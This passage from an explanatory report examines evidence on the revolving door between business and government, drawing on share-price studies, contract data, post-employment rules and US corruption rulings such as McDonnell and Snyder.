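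An abnormal return measures what investors expect, which may differ from what the company later receives. It also leaves out anything they had already priced in. If investors had given the executive an even chance of winning, half the value of a victory would already have been in the share price, so a 1.4 per cent jump would mean victory was worth 2.8 per cent.

Shares in competitors of similar size in the same industry also rose, by an average of 0.6 per cent, in the same window. *Executives in Politics* treats this as a benefit to the whole industry from having one of its executives in office. But two-thirds of business politicians are Republicans, and an industry's shares might also rise because the party it prefers did well. In either case, only about 0.8 percentage points of the gain seem specific to the executive's company.

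Business politicians were more than twice as likely to sit on a congressional committee if it oversaw an industry they had worked in. They also voted differently from other politicians. Among winners of fairly close elections, business politicians scored about 11 points lower out of 100 than other members of their party on a consumer group's ratings, and about 7 points lower on a trade union federation's. On the ratings of the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

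*Executives in Politics* suggests that experience in business may shape what executives believe, so these votes may help their old industry without being meant as favours to a former company. That would be close to what Kwak calls cultural capture, and a company could gain from it without asking for anything.

### Russian companies with a seat in the regional legislature

*Businesspeople in Elected Office* (Szakonyi 2017) uses company accounts, which record what firms received rather than what investors expected. It covers 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures, and compares firms whose directors narrowly won with those whose directors narrowly lost. Winning raised a firm's revenue by 60 per cent and its profitability by 15 per cent over a term in office. The profitability figure appears to be in percentage points, because *Renting Elected Office* (Szakonyi 2016),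 the doctoral thesis behind the article, measures the change in profit as a share of revenue.

Most of these firms were small. The thesis gives their median yearly revenue as about $2.7 million, so a 60 per cent increase would be about $1.6 million. A few good contracts could bring in that much. A large corporation would be very unlikely to grow by the same percentage just because one of its directors had joined a regional legislature.

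To check whether close results in Russian elections were due to luck, Szakonyi compared winners and losers on 21 characteristics of the candidates, their districts and their firms, such as party membership and company size, and found almost no differences. He also left out the elections of December 2011 because of persistent concerns about fraud.

The thesis then examines three ways a seat might have helped. Winning had no clear effect on the firms' tax rates or on how much they borrowed. But among firms that sold to the state, those with a winning candidate received three to five times as much in state contracts as those with a losing one. One regional legislator who ran a company said openly that a seat would help his business reach a necessary "understanding" with officials.

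Superior skill is an unlikely explanation, because the narrow losers ran similar companies. The winners may have received favours or learned about contracts earlier than their competitors. The accounts don't show which, and either would put other bidders at a disadvantage. Some of the gap could also come from officials punishing the losers' firms. If so, a seat would be worth less than 60 per cent compared with never having run.

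A seat was worth much less when many other businesspeople sat in the same legislature. This resembles Brezis's model, in which a company gains from a connection only if its rivals lack one. Seats were worth more in regions with stronger political competition. Szakonyi suggests that a ruling party facing real opponents has to offer more to win over business leaders.

### Business owners who took over a government

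In 2001 the telecommunications tycoon Thaksin Shinawatra became prime minister of Thailand, and several other big business owners joined the cabinet. *Big Business Owners in Politics* (Bunkanwanicha and Wiwattanakantang, 2009) found that Thai business owners were more likely to run for top office if they were richer or if their companies depended more on government concessions, such as the right to run a telephone network. The market value of their companies rose dramatically once the owners were in power.

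*Market Valuation of Political Power* (Bunkanwanicha and Wiwattanakantang, 2008) reports that the shares rose immediately after the 2001 election and kept drifting upwards for two years. If investors had foreseen the whole benefit, the price should have adjusted at once, so the later rise suggests that the government helped these companies more than investors had expected. However, the study covers only a handful of owners, and their companies may have prospered for other reasons.

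In this case there is evidence of the favours themselves. An earlier draft, *Tycoons Turned Leaders*, lists tax breaks granted at the government's discretion, cuts in concession fees and state contracts. The government also restricted foreign investment and made it harder for new competitors to enter the market. This is state capture, because the owners were changing the rules as well as benefiting from how officials applied them. Evidence of specific favours also makes favour a much more convincing explanation than a jump in the share price alone would.

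### A survey of firms that buy laws

Companies without a member in the cabinet may try to buy the rules they want. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2003) studied this in formerly communist countries, using a 1999 business survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The paper uses "state capture" more narrowly than this report does, to mean shaping laws and regulations through private payments to officials.

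Because few managers would admit to buying a law, the interviewers asked managers how often firms like theirs made unofficial payments to influence the content of new rules. Firms whose managers reported such payments counted as captor firms. To measure how widespread capture was in each country, the interviewers also asked how much the sale of parliamentary votes, decrees and court decisions had affected the manager's business.

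In countries where capture was common, captor firms grew faster than other firms and had more secure property rights. Where capture was rare, paying brought no such advantage. Many captor firms were new companies competing with large, older ones that already had ties to the state and did not need to pay for influence.

Business as a whole performed worse in the high-capture countries, and Hellman and colleagues argue that captor firms gained their advantage at the expense of everyone else. Officials could sell protection to individual firms only because the state did not provide it to all of them. Firms that had paid for an advantage also had a reason to block reforms that would remove it.

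The survey cannot establish how much capture contributed to the difference. Fast-growing firms may simply have had more money for bribes, and countries with widespread capture had other economic problems too. Managers whose businesses were failing may have been quicker to blame corrupt competitors. But skill alone does not easily explain the pattern, since payments were associated with faster growth only in countries where many laws were for sale.

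### Share prices when companies hire former officials

For former officials, the event is usually the day a company announces the appointment. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied American financial firms that hired people from their regulators between 2001 and 2015. The firms' shares rose an average of 0.6 per cent relative to their industry, and 0.8 per cent if the new hire joined the board or became one of the top three executives. Their shares did not rise on average when they made other changes among their top three executives.

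For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.8 per cent rise is $80 million, far more than it would pay a director. Some of that rise may reflect what investors learn from the appointment about the company's plans, such as that it intends to deal with a problem that was worrying them.

When a company's share price rises because a former official joins its board, investors must expect some future gain, since a seat that only repaid an old favour would add the cost of the director's pay and bring no new benefit. The gain could come from the former official's knowledge or contacts. It could also come from the official's successors if they see the reward and become more accommodating, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

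Shive and Forster favour the explanation that firms gain knowledge from the former regulators they hire. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator as an executive, the swings in its share price that were specific to the firm shrank by about 7.5 per cent of their average. The firms also reduced their debts relative to their assets, partly by paying smaller dividends. Most of these changes were larger when the executive came from an agency that supervises the safety of banks, and they did not appear when the executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm.

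The firms might have reduced their debt even without the appointments. Shive and Forster think some hired a former regulator because the agency wanted them to take fewer risks, in which case the agency's pressure could explain both the appointment and the lower debt. They accounted for recent regulatory actions, but supervisors also apply a good deal of pressure in private.

The researchers found little sign of weaker enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only published actions, so they conclude merely that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

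Emery and Faccio describe two event studies by Luechinger and Moser, published in 2014 and 2020, which found similar share-price gains in the United States and the European Union. Share prices reacted more strongly when a former EU commissioner joined a company directly from office. This suggests that investors value recent experience in office, but a commissioner's knowledge and contacts both go out of date, so the result does not show whether investors valued the knowledge or the contacts.

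Hu, Ma and Moe (2025), in *The Value of a Politically Connected Board Member*, studied directors who had worked both in government and as lobbyists. After appointing one, companies reported spending less on lobbying, lobbied on fewer bills and faced fewer lawsuits. The companies also paid these directors more than their other directors.

Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to expertise. But companies were more likely to make such an appointment after a run of lawsuits, so the number of lawsuits might have fallen back to normal anyway. A company that spends less on lobbying may also have as much influence as before, if a well-connected director privately does what it used to pay outside lobbyists to do. The public would then know less about it.

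### Government contracts before and after a hire

Government contracts are a more direct measure of what a company receives. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018 to find earlier jobs at 187 federal agencies. Half of those who moved directly from an agency to a company had waited little more than a month. Emery and Faccio then checked whether a company won more contracts from an agency around the time it hired someone who had worked there.

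Companies that hire former officials may already be larger or do more business with the government, so the comparison accounts for these differences. If a company hires someone from the Navy, it takes into account how much business the company normally does with the Navy, how the company is doing with other agencies that year, and how much the Navy is buying from its industry.

The table shows the change in a company's chance of winning at least one contract from the agency in a given year, compared with three or more years before the hire.

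| Year | Hired within two years of leaving the agency | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the hire | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| One year before | +2.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 points | −0.2 points |
| One year after | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| Two years after | +2.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Three or more years after | +2.0 points | −0.8 points |

For direct transitions, the increases in the year before the hire and in the years after it are statistically significant, but the increase in the year of the hire is not. The average chance of a contract across the whole sample was 2.75 per cent, so Emery and Faccio express an increase of 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points as 74 to 87 per cent of the average.

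Those percentages probably exaggerate the change for these companies, which were likely already winning more contracts than average. Emery and Faccio also compared them with companies of similar size, profitability and market valuation in the same industry. The average chance in that group was 5.6 per cent, and hiring was followed by increases of 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points, a still substantial rise of roughly 40 to 55 per cent.

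Companies got no clear benefit from people who had left the agency more than two years earlier (typically fourteen). General ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should not fade so completely. Companies seem to benefit from up-to-date knowledge of the agency or from friends who still work there, which fits the knowledge hypothesis.

### Why the timing does not settle the matter

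Emery and Faccio reason that a quid pro quo should bring a company extra contracts before the official leaves, while the official's knowledge should help it afterwards. They found gains in both periods. In the year before a direct transition, the company's chance of getting a contract had already risen by an amount equal to 75 per cent of the average chance.

They give several reasons for not treating this as evidence of favours. A company that has just won a contract may hire an official to help carry it out. In the comparison with similar companies, the earlier increase was smaller and could be due to chance. It was also no larger in more corrupt states or among companies that had misstated their accounts.

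Emery and Faccio's other test concerns presidential appointees, who have more power than most officials and often expect to lose their posts after an election. For appointees hired in the year after an election, they found no statistically clear increase in the companies' contracts before the hire. This is weak evidence because the test is so imprecise. Its estimates imply an increase of about 4.8 points in the year before the hire, more than twice the figure for all direct transitions, but the true effect could be zero or far larger.

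The increase in contracts after a hire also has more than one possible explanation. If officials still at the agency respond to the reward as De Chiara and Schwarz describe, contracts would rise even if the company had no use for the former official's knowledge. If contacts or knowledge explained the whole gain, contracts would probably fall when the former official left the company, but Emery and Faccio found no clear fall.

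Companies appointed 10 to 29 per cent more former officials from an agency after a typical large increase in its restrictions, apparently because they wanted people who understood the new rules. Knowledge and contacts probably explain more of these hires than repaid favours do, but the contract data cannot show that favours are rare.

### Higher prices after the contract is signed

Even if companies hire former officials for what they know, the public may pay for it. Emery and Faccio examined more than 10 million contracts. The price went up before the work was finished in 2.10 per cent of contracts for companies with a recent former official from the agency, compared with 0.86 per cent for companies without one.

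When a contract's price rose, the increase was also larger at companies with such a person. It averaged about 238 per cent of the contract's original value, compared with 188 per cent at companies without one. The difference of 50 percentage points is 24 per cent of the average increase in the whole sample.

Emery and Faccio use these figures to estimate the cost to the government:

- without a recent former official: 0.86% × 188% = 1.62% of the original value;
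- with a recent former official: 2.10% × 238% = 5.00% of the original value.

The difference is 3.38 per cent. Companies with recent former officials signed contracts worth $813 billion over the period, so the extra cost comes to about $27.5 billion.

This total is very rough because it applies the average percentage increase per contract to the total value of all contracts, although a few big contracts can account for much of the money. Emery and Faccio found that the prices of larger contracts rose more often but by much smaller percentages. A higher price may also have paid for extra work that the agency wanted.

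Companies might also hire former officials when they expect a difficult project, which would be likely to become more expensive anyway, but this cannot easily explain why simple projects became more expensive. Agencies usually buy complex work under cost-plus contracts, which cover the company's costs and add a fee, and simpler work at a fixed price. If difficulty were the explanation, the effect should be strongest in cost-plus contracts, but Emery and Faccio found it clearly only in fixed-price ones. Their cost-plus estimate is imprecise because there were far fewer such contracts.

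A former official may know which price increases an agency will accept and whom to ask. That is real expertise, but the company uses it to get more money out of the agency. The agency could equally be paying higher prices because its officials are reluctant to refuse a former colleague or hope for a similar job themselves.

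## What happened when the rules on later jobs changed

If officials favour companies partly because they hope to work for them, they should behave differently once a rule makes those jobs less valuable. Most such rules limit whom former officials may contact, and few limit which jobs they may take.

### The rules in force

The main American rule is section 207 of the federal criminal code. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) describes it as a set of tiers, from a lifetime ban covering specific matters an official personally handled to a one-year ban on senior officials contacting their former agency on any subject. The table compares these restrictions with the rules for three other groups.

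| Who | Main limits after leaving | Board seats | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal officials | No contact with the government about specific matters they handled; senior officials may not contact their old agency for one year, or two for cabinet members | Allowed, except for some procurement officials | Justice Department |
| Members of the US Congress and senior staff | No lobbying of Congress for two years (senators) or one year (House members); one year for senior staff, who in the House need only avoid their former offices | Allowed | Justice Department |
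| UK ministers and senior civil servants | Must seek advice on new jobs, for up to two years; ministers normally may not lobby the government for two years | Covered, usually allowed with conditions | Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards; Civil Service Commission |
| EU commissioners | Must notify the Commission of new jobs and may not lobby it on their old subjects for two years, or three for its president | Covered; the Commission can refuse | The Commission, advised by an ethics committee |

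If Hale worked for an American agency, she could join the satellite company's board the day after she left. She could also coach its lobbyists, as long as she did not contact her old colleagues herself.

The British government closed its Advisory Committee on Business Appointments in October 2025 and split the work between the two bodies in the table. Neither can fine anyone, but the government can ask a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay severance pay. In the EU, the Court of Justice can take away a former commissioner's pension for a serious breach. Detecting breaches is harder than punishing them. According to *REVOLVE*, a project on revolving doors in the EU, leaked company files showed that the former commissioner Neelie Kroes had advised Uber during her cooling-off period. Kroes has denied that she had any role there at the time.

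*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) reports that forty of the fifty American states had restricted the jobs officials could take after leaving office by December 2025. Massachusetts was the first, in 1962. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had just introduced a rule with those that had not.

### Salaries just below the limit

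Under Section 207, most federal employees count as senior only if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. For a year after leaving, senior employees may not contact their old agency or represent or advise foreign entities. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses nearly 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021 to test whether employees avoided reaching the threshold.

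Suppose an agency would normally have 100 people in every $1,000 pay band around the limit. Once the rule applies, only 50 remain in each of the six bands just above the limit, and the other 300 are paid just below it. Economists call this bunching. Half of the people who would have earned slightly more than the limit have accepted lower pay to escape the restriction. Because the six bands span $6,000, some of them were willing to give up as much as $6,000 a year.

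The size of that sacrifice depends on how much the official expects to gain from leaving. In the simplest version of the paper's model:

share of pay given up = λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is the value of the outside job relative to the government one, and τ is the share of that value lost to the restriction. The discount rate is r, and μ is the growth rate of pay. With a 5 per cent chance of an offer, an outside job worth 1.2 times the present one, a 4 per cent loss and a 6-point gap between r and μ, the official would give up 4 per cent of her pay. Researchers can observe this sacrifice and calculate θ from it. If she really loses only half the assumed share, because she can still give advice behind the scenes, the same sacrifice implies an outside job worth twice as much.

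Kalmenovitz and colleagues found statistically significant bunching in 33 of the 166 agencies they could test. The 33 include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Internal Revenue Service. On average, employees who found it only just worthwhile to stay below the limit gave up $6,388 a year, and 49.8 per cent of those affected responded.

The percentage describes only people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the limit, so it doesn't support the paper's interpretation that nearly half the staff of these agencies were actively considering private jobs. Among employees whose careers the researchers could follow, only 4.3 per cent of those in the 33 agencies ever earned within $5,000 below the limit.

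There is strong evidence that the bunching is deliberate. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until April 2014, and its salaries bunched below the limit only after the exemption ended. A test using a false limit $20,000 lower found significant bunching at only two agencies. The employees who stayed just below the real limit had received more promotions and larger bonuses over their careers than others, so they were not simply poor performers whose pay had stalled. They were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as average to become lobbyists, although the average was only about 0.2 per cent.

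The size of the effect is much less certain, because the figures differ between versions of the paper. The Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises an early version, reports 13 agencies, a sacrifice of $4,000 and about a third of employees responding. A July 2023 draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues reports 35 agencies, a sacrifice of $11,000 and 31 per cent of employees responding. The numbers above come from the October draft.

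### Whether these officials were more lenient

The 33 agencies had about 15 per cent fewer regulations that require paperwork than the other agencies, or roughly nine fewer than the average of 60. Kalmenovitz and colleagues see this as a sign of regulatory capture. The evidence is weak because the other agencies include the Social Security Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, which do very different work. A financial regulator may need fewer forms without being lenient. The estimate is also unstable, since the difference was 51 per cent in the July draft.

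The SEC's loss of its exemption provides a better test. From 2014, enforcement lawyers paid just above the pay limit faced a restriction on later work, while those paid just below it did not. Relative to the lawyers below the limit, those above it then brought more enforcement actions, led more cases, brought more fraud complaints and asked more often to freeze defendants' assets. The restriction made outside jobs less valuable to them, so the hope of those jobs had presumably been making them more lenient.

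After 2014, however, the share of lawyers in the sample who were below the limit rose from 64 to 94 per cent. By those percentages, only about 55 of the 1,502 yearly records come from lawyers above the limit after the change. Lawyers who wanted industry jobs had a reason to stay below it, so the few above it may already have been the most committed to public enforcement. In that case, the restriction could have sorted lawyers into the two groups without making any of them stricter.

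Kalmenovitz also worked on the research by Duchin and colleagues, which found stricter enforcement under agency heads who moved between business and government. Together with the SEC result, this finding makes it hard to predict how a stricter rule on later jobs would affect enforcement across government.

### What a longer ban might do

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their model to estimate how three changes affect leniency and the number of people willing to work for the government.

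| Change | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year restriction instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No restriction for senior staff | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Leniency becomes twice as costly to the official | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Changing the restriction has small effects because the model spreads its cost over the rest of a career. In the model, people join the government at 23 and retire at 65, so someone who leaves after 15 years has 27 working years ahead. One lost year is less than 4 per cent of that. Officials can also avoid the restriction by staying below the pay limit. They would be willing to give up almost twice as much pay to do so if the restriction lasted two years.

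In an article for ProMarket, Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe the third change as making lenient officials twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded. The 50 per cent fall in leniency in their model comes mostly from their assumption that an official's gain from leniency rises roughly in proportion to it, while the expected penalty rises with its square. Suppose each unit of leniency is worth 10 to an official and the expected penalty equals the square of the number of units. She does best with 5 units, or 2.5 if the expected penalty doubles. Any official in such a model would respond in roughly the same way, so the 50 per cent figure is weak evidence about real supervision.

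The model also assumes that leniency improves an official's job prospects. If employers preferred strict officials, as in Che's theory, a longer restriction could weaken enforcement.

### Congressional staff who avoided a pay rise

Congressional staff face a similar restriction. An aide who earns at least 75 per cent of a member's salary may not lobby former colleagues for a year after leaving. That threshold has been $130,500 for most staff since 2009. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching, 2025) studied the pay of 59,471 full-time staff between 2001 and 2016.

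In 1989 Congress restricted the later jobs of staff paid above a certain limit. A 2007 reform made officials tell departing staff whether the restriction covered them, and publish those notices. After the reform, about 18 per cent more staff were paid just below the limit than just above it, a gap that had not existed before. Staff evidently began to avoid the rule only when they thought it would be enforced.

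One former aide told Wirsching that a colleague had turned down a rise, saying "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban". The gap was larger in the Senate, where the restriction covers the whole chamber, than in the House, where it covers only the aide's former offices. Some staff took a pay cut that moved them below the limit. In the year they did so, they were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely than otherwise to leave to become lobbyists. The average chance for all staff was 1.5 per cent.

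Wirsching estimates that those who had moved below the limit brought in about $215,000 of lobbying revenue in the calendar year they left, compared with about $98,000 for those still covered by the restriction. The advantage largely disappeared by the second year after they left, when both groups could contact Congress freely. Clients therefore seem to have been paying for access, since the restriction should have made much less difference if they had wanted expertise.

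Wirsching acknowledges that staff chose to cut their pay, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. Only a small minority avoided the restriction this way, and the reform may still have slowed the revolving door overall. An earlier study by Cain and Drutman found that covered staff became less likely than slightly lower-paid colleagues to turn to lobbying within a year. Part of that difference could come from would-be lobbyists moving into the lower-paid group.

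### State regulators under stricter rules

Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared electricity prices in American states between 1960 and 1996 to check whether restricting regulators' later jobs changes what they decide. State commissioners set the prices that utilities could charge, and a commissioner hoping for a job at a utility might have allowed higher ones.

The laws had no significant effect on prices for homes and commercial customers. Industrial prices were 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law passed, and then the effect faded. This probably overstates the change, because industrial prices were already an estimated 3 to 4 per cent lower in the five years before the law. Those earlier differences could be due to chance, however. Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because utilities' rising costs eventually forced prices up, or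 because the companies found other ways to influence commissioners. Lower prices may discourage investment, as in Salant's model.

The results for insurance give more support to restrictions on later jobs. Each state has a commissioner who checks whether insurers can pay their customers' claims. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) traced the careers of 271 commissioners between 2000 and 2018. About 37 per cent later worked in the insurance industry. While in office, these commissioners carried out 9 per cent fewer financial examinations than the others, and their examinations were 7 per cent less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts. About 30 per cent of all examinations led to a correction, according to Tenekedjieva's conference slides.

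Twelve states changed their rules on later jobs between 2000 and 2017, and all but one tightened them. Most of the new rules stopped former officials from lobbying their old department or representing companies before it. They covered state employees or elected officials in general, so concern about insurance commissioners is unlikely to have prompted them. After the rules became stricter, commissioners who later joined the industry carried out more examinations relative to those who did not.

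These commissioners also became less lenient with large insurers, the most likely future employers. Before the change, their examinations of these companies were 4.1 percentage points less likely than other commissioners' to require a correction. Afterwards, they were 1.5 points more likely to require one. Across all routine examinations, the shift was about as large but could have been due to chance.

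Tenekedjieva concludes that commissioners had been responding to the prospect of later jobs. The study is the best evidence that a restriction can improve oversight, but a new rule may also change which commissioners end up in the industry. If companies stop hiring lenient commissioners for their contacts and choose strict ones for their expertise, those who move to the industry will look stricter even if no commissioner has changed how they regulate.

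Fisman and colleagues describe a third case, from a 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang. When states restricted the later jobs of officials who issue municipal bonds, the bonds became less complicated. That could mean the banks selling them had lost influence. It also fits Brezis's argument that officials create complexity they can later profit from.

The insurance and Congress studies also suggest that companies hire former officials largely for access, not just to show current officials that leniency is rewarded. Former aides under a contact ban brought in less than half as much lobbying revenue while it lasted. Such a ban also makes former commissioners less useful in the government-relations jobs many of them take. Companies may still have other reasons for offering a board seat.

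### Fewer candidates and different careers

Restrictions on later jobs may also put people off public office. Fisman and colleagues examined state legislatures from 1968 to 2022. In recent years, about 12 per cent of legislators have later become lobbyists. The restrictions reduced the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 per cent.

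But elections became less competitive. The average number of new candidates fell by 0.14, from 0.92. Sitting legislators were 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election, and the chance that a candidate stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points, from 31 per cent. Independents and moderates were the most likely to decide against standing. This fits Egerod and Tran's finding that companies prefer moderates as directors, since moderates would then lose the most from a restriction. The results on candidates' education were mixed, so there is no clear evidence that the laws kept out the ablest people.

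A 15 per cent fall in new candidates is surprisingly large, because these laws delay one kind of job by only a year or two and most legislators never take such a job. States may have passed the laws along with other ethics reforms that also made office less attractive. Even so, the result makes the tiny recruitment effect in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model look optimistic, at least for elected office.

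The effect may also depend on which jobs a law restricts. Fisman and colleagues cite research by Gamalerio and Trombetta, who found that Italians elected better-educated local politicians after restrictions were introduced. Those restrictions mainly covered jobs in the public sector and state-owned companies. Fisman and colleagues suggest that such jobs were a safety net for politicians with few other prospects, whereas American lobbying firms want the most capable ones.

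Restrictions on later jobs can shorten officials' time in office as well as lengthen it. Law and Long collected information on 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. The group had served an average of 6.6 years, but commissioners who were legally barred from later working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others. They were also much less likely to take private-sector jobs. The sample is small, and states with and without these bans may have differed in other ways.

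The contrast with state legislators may come from the design of the rules. A commissioner who is permanently barred from working on old cases has a reason to leave early, because each year in office adds to the forbidden work. A legislator who must wait one year after leaving faces the same wait regardless of time served, and can postpone it by staying.

Officials can also leave before a stricter rule takes effect. Florida's insurance commissioner resigned at the end of 2022, days before the state's limit on lobbying a former agency rose from two years to six. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, he joined an insurance company's board and a lobbying firm a few months later. The timing does not show that he had favoured any company. The six-year limit would not have stopped him from joining the board, since it covers only contact with the old agency.

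### Comparing the options

Extending a contact ban is the simplest reform, but nobody has shown that a second year improves decisions much. The insurance study supports having a restriction, and the lobbying revenues of former aides suggest that it works while it is in force, though neither compares one year with two. A longer restriction also gives officials more reason to avoid it.

Changing who is covered looks more promising. Officials have some control over their pay, so a pay threshold lets those most interested in an outside job exempt themselves. A rule could instead cover everyone who decides cases or writes rules, whatever they earn. That would include junior staff such as patent examiners, whose decisions Tabakovic and Wollmann found to favour future employers, but it could also make junior posts harder to fill. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest instead that restrictions increase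 gradually with pay, so that no single pay rise brings a large increase in restrictions.

Closer supervision would deal with favours directly, even when the official hopes for a job that no rule covers. For patent examiners, this could mean a thorough second review of a random sample of approvals. We don't know how much this would help, and honest officials might become too cautious for fear that reviewers would mistake a fair approval for a favour.

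Higher pay would make private-sector jobs less tempting, but the form of the pay matters. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz studied 26,000 senior American regulators and found that performance pay made them leave for the private sector sooner. Government salaries have a ceiling, so regulators who worked harder soon had little more to gain by staying. Their model supports combining performance pay with a higher ceiling. That would cost public money, and no government salary is likely to match what a large company can pay.

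A restriction on board seats is the hardest option to judge. The American studies mostly concern limits on lobbying and contact, which still allow former officials to join boards, and Palmer and Schneer's work suggests that such limits push them towards board seats. British and EU rules do cover board seats, but none of these studies tests whether the rules change the decisions ministers or commissioners make. De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban would exclude fewer officials than a blanket ban, but it would be harder to apply.

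## Court cases and documented cases

Prosecutors who suspect that a job rewarded a favour have to show more than that the job came after the favour. In the United States, the three offences most likely to apply are in sections 201 and 208 of the federal criminal code. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for Hale and the satellite company.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | In Hale's case |
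|---|---|---|
| Bribery, section 201(b) | The official corruptly sought, took or agreed to take something of value in return for being influenced in an official act | She agreed to approve the licence in return for the seat |
| Illegal gratuity, section 201(c) | The official sought, took or agreed to take something of value for or because of an official act | The company gave her the seat as thanks, with no earlier agreement |
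| Conflict of interest, section 208 | The official took a personal and substantial part in a matter, knowing that a company with which she was negotiating a job, or had arranged one, had a financial interest in it | She worked on the application while discussing the seat, even if she decided it honestly |

Bribery carries up to 15 years in prison, a gratuity up to two, and a wilful breach of section 208 up to five. Regulation Tomorrow's *SCOTUS continues to curtail prosecutors* (2024) quotes a definition of bribery that includes payments "made or agreed to before an official act", so a board seat promised before the act counts as a bribe even if the official takes it up years later.

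The gratuity offence also covers former officials, so in principle it could apply to a board seat that nobody had promised. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that prosecutors must tie a gratuity to a particular official act, and a company can nearly always say it is paying a new director for future work. A violation of Section 208 is much easier to prove because it requires no favour.

### McDonnell and the meaning of an official act

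While Robert McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams. Williams's company made a food supplement from a compound found in tobacco, and he wanted the state's universities to study it. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), reproduced by Justia, Williams bought Mrs McDonnell $20,000 worth of designer clothes and paid for a Rolex that she gave her husband. The governor introduced Williams to the state's health secretary, had an aide sent to a meeting with him and hosted events for his company.

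A jury convicted McDonnell of corruption, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions because the trial judge had let the jury treat almost anything a governor does as an official act. The Court defined an official act as a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, such as a lawsuit, a hearing or an agency's determination. Pressuring another official to make such a decision also counts, as does advising another official while knowing that they will base the decision on the advice. Arranging a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not enough by itself.

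Arranging meetings for constituents is an ordinary part of politics. The Court was concerned that, under the government's reading, officials might risk prosecution for helping a union official worried about a plant closure if the union had once given money to their campaigns. The Justice Department dropped the case later in 2016.

Hale's licence would clearly be an official act. A minister who only made introductions for a company and then joined its board would probably be safe from a bribery charge. Much of what companies want from senior officials is introductions and encouragement, which the ruling does not cover.

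The opinion is more favourable to prosecutors on the other half of the exchange. The agreement "need not be explicit", and a jury can infer one if the official accepted something of value knowing that the giver expected an official act in return. But Hale had received nothing when she approved the licence, and the company may never have approached her. If she was relying only on what had happened to her predecessors, there was no agreement for a jury to find. The economic models show why such an exchange does not need one.

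### Snyder and payments made afterwards

In 2013, when James Snyder was mayor, the city of Portage, Indiana, awarded two contracts to a local truck company, Great Lakes Peterbilt, and bought five rubbish trucks for about $1.1 million (Defender Services Office, 2024). The company paid Snyder $13,000 in 2014. According to SCOTUSblog, he maintained that the payment was for consulting, while prosecutors called it an illegal gratuity. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

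Prosecutors charged James Snyder, a former mayor of Portage, Indiana, under section 666, which makes it a crime for state and local officials to accept anything of value corruptly, "intending to be influenced or rewarded", in connection with business worth $5,000 or more. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this law forbids bribes but not gratuities for past acts.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion gave six reasons. Three concerned how Congress had written the law:

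- its wording resembles the bribery rule for federal officials much more than the gratuity rule;
- in 1986, as Courthouse News notes, Congress removed a part of the original 1984 statute that had extended a similar gratuity ban to state and local officials;
- Congress had put bribes and gratuities in separate provisions for federal officials, so it would be odd to combine them in one for everybody else.

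The other three concerned the consequences of the government's reading. A mayor could have received ten years in prison for a gratuity for which a federal official would face at most two. Federal prosecutors would have overridden the varied gift rules of states and cities. And officials would not have clearly known which gifts were criminal, since the government could not say when an innocent present to a teacher or a rubbish collector would become a crime.

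Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that "rewarded" plainly covers a payment made afterwards. She thought the word "corruptly" and the $5,000 threshold were enough to protect people who accept small gifts, and pointed out that prosecutors had not been pursuing teachers. Above the Law (2024), a legal news site, challenges the argument about local rules by noting that states also have their own bribery laws, yet nobody doubts that Congress can punish bribery too. This is a good answer to one of the six reasons, but the mismatch in penalties is harder to explain.

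The ruling interprets only section 666, which applies to most state and local officials and to people who work for other organisations that receive substantial federal funds. Section 201 still bars federal officials from accepting gratuities, and states can still prosecute their own officials. If Hale worked for a federal agency, accepting a board seat given as thanks could be a federal crime. If she worked for a state agency, only state law could punish it, unless prosecutors proved that she had agreed to the seat before doing the favour.

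Proof of bribery can be hard to find even when the circumstances look bad. Ballotpedia's *Snyder v. United States* recounts trial evidence that the city's bidding terms had been tailored to suit the truck company and that Snyder was in contact with only that bidder. Such evidence points to favouritism, but a bribery conviction also requires an agreement made before the contract was awarded. *US Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Does Not Criminalize Gratuities* (Good, Junck and colleagues, 2024) places the ruling in a line of decisions, going back to at least 2010, in which the Court has gradually narrowed corruption law.

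### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

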